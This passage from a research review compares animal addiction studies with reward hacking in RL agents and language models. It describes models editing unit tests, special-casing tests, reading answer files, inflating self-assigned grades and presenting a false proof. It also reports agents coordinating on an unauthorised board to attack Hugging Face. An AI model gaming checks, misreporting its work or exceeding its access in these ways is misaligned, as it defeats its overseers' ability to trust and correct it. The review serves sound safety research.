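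Agents also found a different exploit that needed no button. In DoorKey, some agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. With rescaled feedback, none of 20 agents ended up doing this when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. Metoyer predicted the same habit in KeyCorridor. It appeared early in training, but almost every agent abandoned it, and all of them solved the task.

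The agents that repeatedly picked up and dropped a key are closer to the popular picture of a compulsive rat than the agents with the button are. At the fastest growth rate, these two actions made up about half or more of everything they did, in episodes that lasted the full 640 steps. They lost reward by doing this, because their other two needs stayed near the maximum.

Metoyer suspected that these agents had settled into the habit before discovering the goal, and tried starting some of them in the goal's room early in training. This should have reduced the number of key-droppers to four or fewer out of 20, but ten agents still became key-droppers, compared with nine without the early starts. Early experience of a better reward did not protect the agents, at least from this form of reward hacking. This is a single negative result, and the agents got that early experience without having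 to find the key or open the door.

### Drives chosen by a search

In the first study, a person designed the needs. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) examined whether a process loosely like evolution would produce safer ones. Each candidate had four needs, tied to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing something. Each need had three numbers: how much it counted, how far the event relieved it, and how fast it grew back.

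Metoyer used two search methods to generate 120 candidates each. One sampled at random, while the other, CMA-ES, sampled mostly near candidates that had scored well. Metoyer trained agents with each candidate on DoorKey and on UnlockPickup, another task with a key and a door, and scored the candidate by how well the agents learned. Metoyer then retested the top three candidates from each method and kept the best one from each. The plan was in a public repository before the search began.

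The CMA-ES winner helped agents learn a harder version of KeyCorridor, a task that was not used in the search. Their average success over training was 0.46, compared with 0.004 for agents rewarded only for the task and 0.06 for agents that also had a novelty bonus. Agents with needs designed by hand around that task's key and locked door averaged 0.77.

Metoyer then retrained agents with the CMA-ES winner on DoorKey and gave half of them a free reset button. Average success was 0.829 without the button and 0.136 with it, and the number of solved runs fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Agents rewarded only for the task did better than those with the button, averaging 0.286, though in a separate set of runs. The agents with the button again behaved rather randomly, and at the end of training they pressed it on only 8 per cent of steps.

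The search did not select against this weakness because no candidate had encountered a reset button. The same reasoning applies to evolved drives. Rats' ancestors had to find food and avoid danger, but none had an electrode in the medial forebrain bundle, so natural selection could not have favoured brains that resist one. A drive can suit an animal's normal surroundings and still fail when something new satisfies it directly.

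The experiment illustrates this argument but is a weak test of it. Evolution adjusted far more than twelve numbers, and real animals have other controls on their behaviour, such as pain and fatigue. The rewards chosen by CMA-ES and by random search did not differ reliably on the two tasks used to select them, so the result depends little on anything specific to evolution.

Selection may still help against tampering. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the search. This could work because the formula allows a need to count negatively, and resetting such a need reduces the agent's reward. A search that included the button might therefore produce a need that deters the agent from pressing it, but nobody has run that search.

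### A drug in the game of Snake

*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) describes an earlier attempt to produce addiction in a program, using the video game Snake. The snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. On an eight-by-eight grid, an ordinary seed gave a reward of 20 and lengthened the snake by one square. A "drug" gave more reward but made the snake grow faster, which made an early death more likely.

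| Setting | Reward from drug | Squares added by drug |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Weak drug | 30 | 4 |
| Strong drug | 120 | 8 |

Agents trained with either drug scored lower than the baseline agents. They ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant, so this is weak evidence of addiction. The drug was also part of the game, and eating it did not interfere with the scoring.

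The strong drug did not meet the paper's own condition for guaranteed addiction either. If the drug is worth *k* seeds, the condition is

$$\frac{k-1}{\gamma} > n^2 - L_0,$$

where *n* is the width of the grid and *L*₀ the snake's starting length. The right-hand side is 64 − 4, or 60. With *k* at 6 and γ at 0.9, the left-hand side is only about 5.6. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so addiction could still have occurred, but the experiment did not test the theory as intended. Behzadan and colleagues thought the agents might have settled on a mediocre policy that better exploration would have fixed. That would make the Snake result another failure of learning, like Metoyer's.

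Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave simulated agents a choice between walking to a goal that rewarded them once and staying on a drug tile that rewarded them repeatedly. Prasad trained ten agents at each of four doses. At the two lowest doses, the agents spent 2 per cent of their time or less on the drug tile. At the next two they spent 50 and 76 per cent, and past a threshold they gave up the goal altogether. The habit faded when Prasad removed the drug's reward, much as rats stop pressing a lever for brain stimulation when the current is off.

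These agents could gain more by staying, because the tile's many small rewards could add up to more than the goal's single reward. The previous section's maximiser would also switch at a threshold. *AIXIjs* (2017), a set of software demonstrations, includes an extreme case in which one tile of a grid world lets the agent replace all its future rewards with the largest number the program can handle, about 10¹⁶, which is more than any collection of ordinary rewards could provide.

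### The noisy TV

Curiosity can also trap an agent. An exploration bonus based on prediction errors normally fades as the agent learns what to expect, but it doesn't fade for truly random events, because the agent can never learn to predict them. If a television shows one of eight channels at random whenever the agent changes channel, each change gives the agent three bits of surprise, no matter how often it has done this before.

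Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, implemented the noisy TV thought experiment in a maze of nine rooms that an agent had to cross to reach a goal. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents that also received a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. When they added a television and an action to change its channel, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

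One prediction is that a novelty bonus protects against tampering, because a self-administered reward soon stops being new. This holds for a button that does the same thing each time, but not for one that produces endless random variety.

In Metoyer's tasks, the policy that earned the most reward solved the task, but in other settings the reward itself can be at fault. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves this for a machine whose alarm may ring once or never. At the start, an agent makes a permanent choice between finding out whether the alarm will ever ring, which turns off a colourful display, and keeping the display without finding out. The display responds partly at random to the agent's button presses, and the agent already knows the odds, so it learns nothing by watching. An agent that maximises a prediction-error reward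 still always keeps the display. So does an agent that maximises a bonus for rarely seen observations, if its score covers at least 64 steps. Because keeping the display earns these agents the most reward, a better learning algorithm would only make them choose it more reliably.

Researchers have since tried rewarding agents for learning instead of surprise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) rewards an agent when its predictions become more accurate than an earlier version's. Random noise produces no reward on average, because practice doesn't improve the agent's predictions of it. In one test, an extra action froze a simulated car and showed the agent random observations. With this method, the share of possible situations the agent explored fell from 77 to 67 per cent, a drop of about an eighth. Six other methods lost between a third and 86 per cent of their coverage.

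Other recent results are mixed. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), an agent explored an entire grid world despite a noisy TV. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that a bonus for raw prediction error fails completely when there is noise. It also reports that agents with a bonus for unfamiliar locations still spent nearly half their time in the noisy part of the world late in training. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) found that a novelty-seeking agent spent two to four times as long in the TV's room as an agent trained to reach a goal, even after it had found the goal. But the TV lowered the novelty-seeker's success rate by only about 11 per cent, so a distraction can take up much of an agent's time without greatly reducing its success.

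Rewarding an agent for learning removes its attraction to noise, but it would not stop the agent from using a button that writes directly to its reward.

### Language models in grid worlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of safety tests for grid-world agents into text that language models could read. Each test has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted. Çağatan and Zhao first tested four models, including GPT-5-mini, without further training.

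In one test of tampering, the agent should water tomato plants but can use a bucket to make every plant look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden reward of 3.4. The maximums are about 55 and 15, respectively, so it fell far short of fully exploiting the bucket. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both, showing no sign of tampering. The prompts did not explain the goal or the reward, so stepping on the bucket may not have been deliberate tampering.

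In another test, the agent can drink whisky, which resembles a drug. Drinking it gives a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random. All four models came close to the best possible score.

Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the tests. They left out the tomato test, so this part of the study covers reward hacking but not tampering. In one test, a short route carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The models learned to take the short route, and the largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 but a hidden reward of about 25.

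In a boat race, the language models learned to step back and forth over one tile that gave reward. They got a reward of about 22 this way, while completing laps would have given about 50. Metoyer's button also gave less reward than the task, but Metoyer's agents kept acting almost at random, while the language models settled on the exploit too early. They could read the map well enough to find the nearest reward at once, and they never tried a full lap.

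Several attempts to make the models explore more did not help. Neither giving separate feedback for each step nor showing the models more of their own history made a difference. In the supervisor test, a prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut without preventing it, as group housing delayed rats' heroin habit. A small bonus for varied choices had no effect on the exploits, and a bonus ten times larger made the models produce nonsense.

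### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have varied the number of other rewards an agent can earn while a tampering action is available, so the central prediction from the enrichment research is untested in simulated agents. Metoyer varied how much tampering required of the agent and how fast its needs grew, and Prasad varied the size of the drug's reward, but both kept the other rewards fixed. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses a more suitable setting, in which an agent can press a cell for an unearned reward of 5 or raise its score legitimately by moving a box upwards. However, the experiment compares learning methods, not surroundings with more and fewer other rewards.

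An experiment could adapt Metoyer's DoorKey task by giving some agents only the goal and the reset button, and others several smaller tasks as well. All the agents would need the same set of actions, so that the button was equally easy to find. The experiment would also have to separate the number of rewards from their total value, for example by dividing the same total among one, four or sixteen tasks.

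The results suggest that a valuable alternative would not be enough to draw agents away from the button. Solving DoorKey was already worth about twice as much as relying on the button, and the agents still didn't learn to do it. Small rewards that an agent often meets by chance might compete with the button better than one large reward at the end of a long route. But making the task easier may not help much. Agents rewarded only for the task solved KeyCorridor in all 20 runs, while those with needs and a button solved it in none.

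## Language models: task conditions that raise or lower reward hacking

Çağatan and Zhao's small models learned their shortcuts while training in a grid world. Most tests of larger language models take place after training, when a score gained by cheating no longer changes the model. Experimenters can vary what the model reads, which tools it has and how hard the task is. These experiments can show under what conditions a trained model cheats, but not how it acquired the tendency.

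### Planted shortcuts in text games

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built text games that contained shortcuts, and software recorded a hack whenever the model used one. In each game, the model could also browse simulated files. In single-player games, one file might contain the answer and another the game's source code, which had a bug. The Wordle code, for example, completed guesses that were too short with letters from the secret word. In two-player games, the model could read its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent read.

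Most of these shortcuts are reward hacking without tampering, because the model does not alter the scoring. Roth and colleagues made three of the games harder in five steps to test whether difficulty affected reward hacking.

| Game | What changed | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | Guesses allowed | 6 | 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks to move | 3 | 7 |
| 15-Puzzle | Random moves used to scramble the board | 5 | 50 |

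The five models tested were OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus. Each model played each game ten times at each difficulty level, for 750 plays in total. For most models and games, hacking rose steadily with difficulty.

The definition of value predicts this, because making a game harder lowers the chance of an honest win but leaves the answer file as useful as before. But part of the rise in Tower of Hanoi could be accidental, since the bug there let a player put a large disk on a smaller one, which a model might do by mistake. The shortest solution takes 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven. If a model made an illegal move by mistake on 1 per cent of its turns (an invented rate), it would make at least one in 7 per cent of the short games and 72 per cent of the long ones, with no change in its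 willingness to cheat. Wordle is a better test, because its harder versions give the model fewer turns in which to make a mistake.

Roth and colleagues also made the shortcut harder to reach. They put Wordle's answers at six levels of difficulty, from a file whose location the prompt gave to an encrypted file deep among decoys, and ran each model 30 times at each level. Hacking fell at each step. Qwen and Kimi opened the file every time when the prompt told them where it was, and never when they had to look for it, even if listing the files took only one command. This pattern would fit extremely elastic demand, but it could also arise if the models never searched for the file, just as a rat doesn't press a lever it has never found.

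### Coding tasks with no honest solution

Programmers check code with unit tests, short programs that compare its output with the expected result. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered these tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the instructions implied that a function should return 2, a test might accept only 3. The researchers told models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any model that passed must have cheated.

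ImpossibleBench contains two altered versions of each of 103 short programming problems and 349 repair jobs from real software projects. One version changes a single expected test result, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the repair jobs with a changed result and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9 per cent of the short problems with a changed result.

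Some of this cheating was reward tampering. When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on the contradictory repair jobs, they edited the tests more than 79 per cent of the time. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including code that recognised a particular test and returned the output needed to pass it. Making the tests read-only stopped the editing but not the other methods. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, though the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

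Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, the opposite of Roth's result on difficulty. The two results are compatible because difficulty meant different things in the two studies. In Roth's games, a harder task reduced the chance of an honest win. In ImpossibleBench, that chance was always zero, and a harder task mainly made cheating more difficult because the model had to understand more of the code first. ImpossibleBench also counts only successful cheating, so failed attempts to cheat on hard tasks would not be recorded.

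Several changes to the task affected how often models cheated when the tests contradicted each other.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to stop and report faulty tests | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| The same | Short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| The same | Repair jobs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| The same | Repair jobs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
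| Allow several attempts, with feedback on failures | Repair jobs | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |
| Let the model end the task by calling for a human | Repair jobs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| The same | Repair jobs | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Of these changes, the last is most like giving an animal something else to do. The instructions already told the model to stop if it found a faulty test, but when it stopped, the software reported a failed submission and sent it back to work. The new option let a model that spotted the contradiction end the task. Claude Opus 4.1 responded much less to this option than the OpenAI models did.

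The exit also ended the run immediately, so the model had no later opportunity to cheat. The exit came with an instruction to use it when the task contained errors, and that instruction may have worked partly as a hint. An experiment could separate these effects by giving some models the same hint without letting them leave.

ImpossibleBench can't show how much of the cheating happened because the tasks were impossible, since it has no equally reliable count of cheating on solvable tasks. Zhong and colleagues used language models to flag possible cheating in successful attempts at the original, solvable tasks, then read some of the flagged transcripts. Most of the transcripts they read did contain cheating, so models sometimes cheat even when they could succeed honestly.

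### Unsolved tasks in the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, when about 1,200 of them began communicating through an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR investigated with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake.

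According to OpenAI's own technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. OpenAI adds that agents could be more likely to join in when their tasks were harder and when they did more reasoning.

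Misconduct was concentrated in unsolved tasks, but that doesn't prove that impossibility made the agents more willing to cheat. An agent that solves its task can stop, while one with an impossible task keeps working and has more time to find the board. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up. The agents also didn't act independently. One of them assigned work to hundreds of others, and METR found that nine agents in a random sample of 30 had received work originating from it. The 700 attackers are therefore much weaker evidence than 700 separate decisions would be.

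The main model involved was also an unusually persistent research prototype, running without the safeguards OpenAI gives its customers. In later preliminary tests, OpenAI found that adding its customer instructions and software could cut the tendency to break into outside systems by more than 99 per cent.

### Threats and instructions

Roth and colleagues tested whether threats lead to cheating, as failure may, by using prompts with three levels of pressure. At the lowest, they told the model to win. At the middle, they promised a reward for winning and punishment for losing. At the highest, they added that the model would be replaced by another if it lost or played too slowly. Hacking changed little, and Claude and Gemini hacked *less* under more pressure.

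Instructions to follow the rules had a clearer effect. Hacking fell in every model given them, and fell further when the prompt explicitly forbade hacking, though some hacking remained.

A simple model of the choice shows why the weak effect of threats is surprising. Let *W* be the weight the model's choices give to winning, and let *c* be a reluctance to cheat that it acquired in training. If a shortcut wins with probability $p_s$ and honest play with probability $p_h$, the model cheats when

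$$W(p_s - p_h) > c.$$

Suppose the shortcut always works, honest play wins 70 per cent of the time, *W* is 1 and *c* is 0.5. The left-hand side is 0.3, which is below *c*, so the model plays honestly. If a harder game lowers the honest win rate to 30 per cent, the left-hand side rises to 0.7 and the model cheats. If a threat doubled *W* in the easier game, the left-hand side would rise to 0.6, so the model should cheat then too.

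The threats in the prompts may not have raised *W* much. They may also have raised *c*, because the punishment was for "making mistakes" as well as for losing, and a model could treat breaking a rule as a mistake. That might explain why Claude and Gemini hacked less. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect, because each model played only 30 games at each level of pressure. If a model hacked in about half of its games, the difference in hacking rate between two levels would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

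### Signals of desperation inside the model

Pressure seems to matter more when researchers measure it inside the model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They fed the stories back into the model, averaged its internal activity for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a pattern for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm", which they could measure in other situations and also strengthen or weaken artificially, which is called steering.

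Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary of the same research, describes coding tasks that the model could not complete honestly. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" pattern was weak during the first attempt, grew after each failure and peaked when the model considered cheating. It faded once the cheat passed the tests. Across a set of similar tasks, strengthening "desperate" increased reward hacking and strengthening "calm" reduced it.

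The steering results are evidence that the "desperate" pattern helps cause the cheating, but they do not show that the model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a lasting emotional state in the model's activity, because the patterns mostly reflect whatever the model is reading or about to write. Visible emotion was also an unreliable warning of cheating, since the model with the strengthened pattern sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

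Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, describes similar patterns during repeated failure, which in some cases came before reward hacking. In one example, the model tried to prove an inequality that could not be proved. "Desperate" rose as its attempts failed, then dropped when it settled for proving a trivial case in which the free variables were zero. The model went over this approach 56 times, then confidently presented an incorrect proof.

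In another example, a tool the model needed to answer a simple question returned nothing. The model tried 847 times, with increasingly unusual workarounds, and eventually drafted an apology for being unable to answer. Olds's rat pressed only about seven more times after the current stopped. The model kept trying new things, unlike a zoo animal that paces the same route over and over. Its "desperate" pattern was strong, but it was preparing to admit that it had failed, so a strong pattern doesn't have to end in a false success.

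These findings are compatible with the weak effect of threats. In the coding tasks, the "desperate" pattern grew with the model's own failures. Roth's threats came in the opening instructions, and their effect on the pattern might have faded by the time the model chose its moves. Steering can also activate a pattern more strongly than a prompt would. Roth and colleagues did not measure their models' internal activity, so we don't know whether the threats activated the pattern. An experimenter could find out by measuring the pattern while varying threats and failures separately.

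### Is repeated hacking addictive?

Roth and colleagues tested what happens after a successful hack by having models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games and an answer file available throughout. They ran 20 sessions with each of GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen and Kimi never hacked in this set-up. The other three often needed several games to find the file, but after using it once, they almost always used it again, a pattern Roth and colleagues call "addictive".

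Hacking would count as compulsive only if it continued despite serious harm or loss, and the shortcut had no measured downside in this experiment. Opening files did not use up a guess, and reading the answer reliably led to more wins. By contrast, some mice accept foot shocks to get stimulation.

Memory could explain the repetition. A model that has found the file no longer has to search for it, just as Olds's rats ran the maze faster once they knew where the current was. In one game, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that a file had helped it in the previous game and considered whether the same approach would work again. Roth and colleagues cite such reasoning as a sign that the hacking was deliberate, but deliberately reusing a trick that works and has no drawback is ordinary learning.

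Differences between sessions could produce the same pattern even if no game affected the next. Suppose the model hacks in 90 per cent of games in half of the sessions, perhaps because it decided early on that the files were fair to use, and in 10 per cent of games in the other half. The overall rate is 50 per cent. But a session with a hack in the first game is probably one of the first kind, so the chance of a hack in the second game is

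$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2}{0.5} = 0.82.$$

An experimenter could rule out such differences by assigning the history at random. Some sessions would start with a record of a game in which the model used the file, and others with one that only mentioned the file's location. If both groups hacked equally often, knowing the location would be enough to explain the repetition. Rossi and Stutz did something similar when they played recorded stimulation back to their rats, which separated the effect of the current from the effect of working for it.

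Testing for compulsion would require a penalty for looking at the file. Suppose a model wins 70 per cent of games honestly and all of them with the file, so that looking is worth 0.3 of a win. If the rules deducted half a win for each look, a model trying to maximise its score should stop. The experimenter would also have to check that the model avoids the same deduction for something harmless, such as a hint, because the test only works if deductions affect the model's choices. A model that gave up hints to avoid the deduction but kept looking at the file would be much closer to a compulsive animal.

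Another test would be to make the file worthless, say by leaving the previous game's answer in it. A model that kept submitting this answer after seeing it fail would be acting out of habit, like the rats that pressed for water they did not drink. Roth and colleagues tried neither a charge nor a worthless file, so their result shows persistence but does not establish addiction.

### Models that grade themselves

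In all these experiments, something other than the model decided whether it had succeeded. Africa and Ting had the model decide this itself during training, so the reward could change its behaviour. They trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence.

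The training had three versions. In the first, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward. The model answered and then graded itself in the same way in the last two versions, so comparing them shows what changes when a model controls its reward.

When Llama's own grades set its reward on the summarising task, the reward climbed to about 0.95 out of 1 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With outside grading, both were around 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation by subtracting average accuracy from the average grade. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when Llama's grades set the reward and 0.55 when they did not, so controlling the reward accounted for roughly 0.37. The other 0.55 may be partly an artefact, because the outside measure counted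 words shared with a reference summary, and even a good summary in different words scores well below 1.

Inflation was only about 0.20 for judging reviews when the grade set the reward. Africa and Ting suggest that manipulation is more tempting when a task is ambiguous. Different scoring methods make that comparison unreliable, but their mathematics gives a related reason to expect it. If manipulation always earns 1 and honest work earns at most *r* per step, manipulating now is better by at least 1 − *r*. A model that does well honestly therefore has less to gain from falsifying its grade. The gap is at least 0.8 when honest work earns no more than 0.2, but may be as little as 0.05 when it can earn 0.95.

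Mistral still got about 75 per cent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model might treat accurate work and manipulation as two sources of reward that add up, but in this version a correct answer earned nothing by itself. Mistral may have kept its accuracy because nothing in the training pushed it to answer badly.

### Impossible tasks and barren cages

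Self-grading is close to a barren cage, because the grade is the only reward. An impossible task is slightly different, because the grader would reward reaching the goal but the model can't reach it by honest means. If the grader's approval is the only reward available, Herrnstein's *R*ₑ, the reward from everything else, is close to zero, and his equation predicts that the model will cheat about as often as it can.

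GPT-5 failed 46 per cent of the contradictory repair jobs, which it could pass only by cheating. It may not have found a way to cheat in some of them, but the large effect of instructions on the short problems suggests that restraint learned in training also played a part, whereas a rat has no comparable training against pressing a lever.

Meagher and Mason's mink in bare cages behaved as if they were bored. A model with an impossible task has plenty to do but can't succeed at it, which is closer to the frustration that Mason and colleagues thought lay behind much pacing. The patterns that Anthropic measured during repeated failure, "desperate" and "frustrated", also fit frustration better than boredom, at least as descriptions of the situation.

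The closest match among the animal experiments is probably the one in which Cantin and colleagues made rats work harder for sweet water until nearly all of them switched to cocaine. The cage was no barer than before, but the good alternative had become harder to get. Making Wordle more difficult likewise makes an honest win harder to get, and an impossible task rules it out entirely.

If so, experimenters could reduce cheating either by making the assigned task solvable or by offering the model something else worth doing. The option to call for a human is similar, but it ends the work without giving the model another way to score. Roth's Wordle could provide a better test if a model facing an almost impossible word could switch to a different puzzle worth the same points, with the answer file still one command away. The experimenter could then vary the number and difficulty of the other puzzles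 while keeping the original word and the shortcut the same.

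## Training history: does more varied training reduce reward-seeking?

The text games and coding tasks show when trained models cheat, but a model's readiness to cheat comes from its training, the closest equivalent to an animal's upbringing. Varied training might make a model less likely to cheat, much as enriched housing seems to protect rats, or it might teach the model to seek high grades, because a grade is the one thing all its tasks have in common.

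### Moving the coin

Training often leaves it unclear what earned the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions two well-known cases. A program meant to detect pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. An agent in the video game CoinRun, rewarded for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of each level, learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. When Langosco and colleagues (2022) moved the coin, the agent often ran straight past it.

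When the coin is always on the right, running right and seeking the coin earn the same reward, so training does not favour either. Suppose the designer moves the coin in a fraction *q* of the training levels, and an agent that just runs right misses it in all of those. That agent collects an average of 1 − *q* coins per level, while a coin-seeking agent still collects one. If *q* is 0.1, running right misses one coin in ten, and training starts to favour seeking the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that randomising the coin's position in even a small share of the training levels made the failure less common.

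CoinRun generates its levels automatically, so the agent had already trained on many layouts with different platforms and obstacles. That variety didn't help, because running right worked in all of them. The number of different levels mattered less than whether the coin was sometimes away from the right-hand wall.

Brown and Young (2026) studied the same problem on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on over 100 different sequences of one or more tasks, then observed them in over 250 environments unlike the training ones. They found that salient features were an important influence on the agents' behaviour. This is another difficulty for a designer who relies on variety, because a wrong cue may be more conspicuous to the agent than the right one.

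### How a trait spreads when nothing rewards it

Running right was a side effect of rewarding something else. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive exactly how much such a side effect should grow at each training step. Their result is the Price equation, which biologists already use to describe natural selection.

Let *s* measure how strongly a particular output shows some trait, such as flattery, and let *T* be the average of *s* over everything the model might produce. A training step makes some outputs more likely and others less. Let ω be an output's new probability divided by its old one. The change in the average is then

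$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

The second term covers cases where the same output scores differently after the step, which can happen if *s* measures activity inside the model. The term is zero for a trait that can be judged from the output alone, such as flattery, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. That leaves the covariance between the trait and the change in probability.

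Suppose 20 per cent of a model's outputs flatter the user, and a training step makes each of those 1.2 times as likely and every other output 0.95 times as likely. Flattery rises to 0.2 × 1.2, or 24 per cent of outputs. This four-point rise equals the covariance between whether an output is flattering and its multiplier, which is 0.04. Flattery can increase this way even if the reward doesn't measure it directly, as long as flattering outputs tend to score well.

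Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation in a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers each. Only answer quality affected the reward. Traits that tended to accompany good answers became more common, and those that tended to accompany bad answers became rarer. A trait that no answer showed could not spread.

They then trained a small language model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In different runs the suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. Each question had four options, so a suggestion that was right 25 per cent of the time was no better than a guess, but copying one that was right 90 per cent of the time would usually earn the reward. The researchers then used 512 further questions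 to measure how much wrong suggestions shifted the model's answers towards them. The equation's estimates closely followed the measured changes.

The covariance in the equation is an average over all training tasks, so variety should help when a behavior raises reward in some tasks and lowers it in others. If running right raises reward in half the levels and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the two effects cancel and training stops strengthening the habit. Narrow forms of reward hacking should respond in the same way. For example, a coding model might learn to mark difficult tests as "skip", which works with some graders and fails with others. Training with a wider range of graders would reward this less often.

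Working out what the grader will reward can increase a model's reward in every task. Adding a new task with a new grader doesn't stop this strategy from working, and it gives the model more practice at it.

### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the contrastive method, argues that more varied training may not remove reward-seeking. Designers normally deal with a wrong cue, as in CoinRun, by adding situations where following it loses reward. But a model that correctly anticipates each grader loses nothing in the new situations. It may behave exactly like a model that wants to do what its developers intended, and training can't penalise a difference that never shows up in the outputs.

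That is a reason to doubt that variety removes reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, a theoretical post from 2026, goes further and gives conditions under which variety would increase it. The post sorts a model's attempts at a task by whether the model reasoned about getting reward. Three factors then determine which kind of attempt becomes dominant.

The first is the *skill gap*, the difference in success between attempts that include reasoning about reward and attempts that don't. Thinking about the grader might help when the instructions are vague, for instance, because the model can consider what an automatic test is likely to check. *Learnability* is how fast each approach improves with practice. A model that is initially bad at guessing what graders want can still become a reward-seeker if it improves at this faster than at the task. *Transfer* is how much practice on one task helps with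 another, and it applies both to the skills and to the inclination to think about reward.

On a single task, a positive skill gap gives reward-seeking a head start. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 1 per cent of attempts and succeeds in 60 per cent of those, against 30 per cent of the rest. If each round of training multiplies each kind of attempt in proportion to its success, then

$$\text{new odds of reward-seeking} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{success with it}}{\text{success without it}},$$

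and the odds double in the first round. But the model is also learning to do the task directly. If its success without thinking about the grader climbs from 30 to 40, 50 and then 60 per cent, the odds grow by factors of 2, 1.5 and 1.2 and then stop growing. They end up 3.6 times as high as they started, which makes reward-seeking 3.5 per cent of attempts. The model has learned the task before reward-seeking could take over.

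Training can also be divided among several tasks, each of which needs its own three rounds of practice before the direct approach catches up. If the inclination to think about the grader carries over from one task to another, every task strengthens it. The table shows the share of attempts that are reward-seeking after 150 rounds across all tasks, so with fifty tasks each gets three rounds. "Ten per cent transfer" means that a change in the log-odds on one task produces a tenth of that change on every other task.

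| Number of tasks | No transfer | Ten per cent transfer | Full transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 3.5% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The numbers are invented and the rule is simpler than the post's, but both results depend on the same assumption that the inclination to think about reward transfers between tasks, while the skill of doing each task directly must be learned from scratch. If direct skill also transferred completely, fifty tasks would behave like one, and reward-seeking would never rise above 3.5 per cent.

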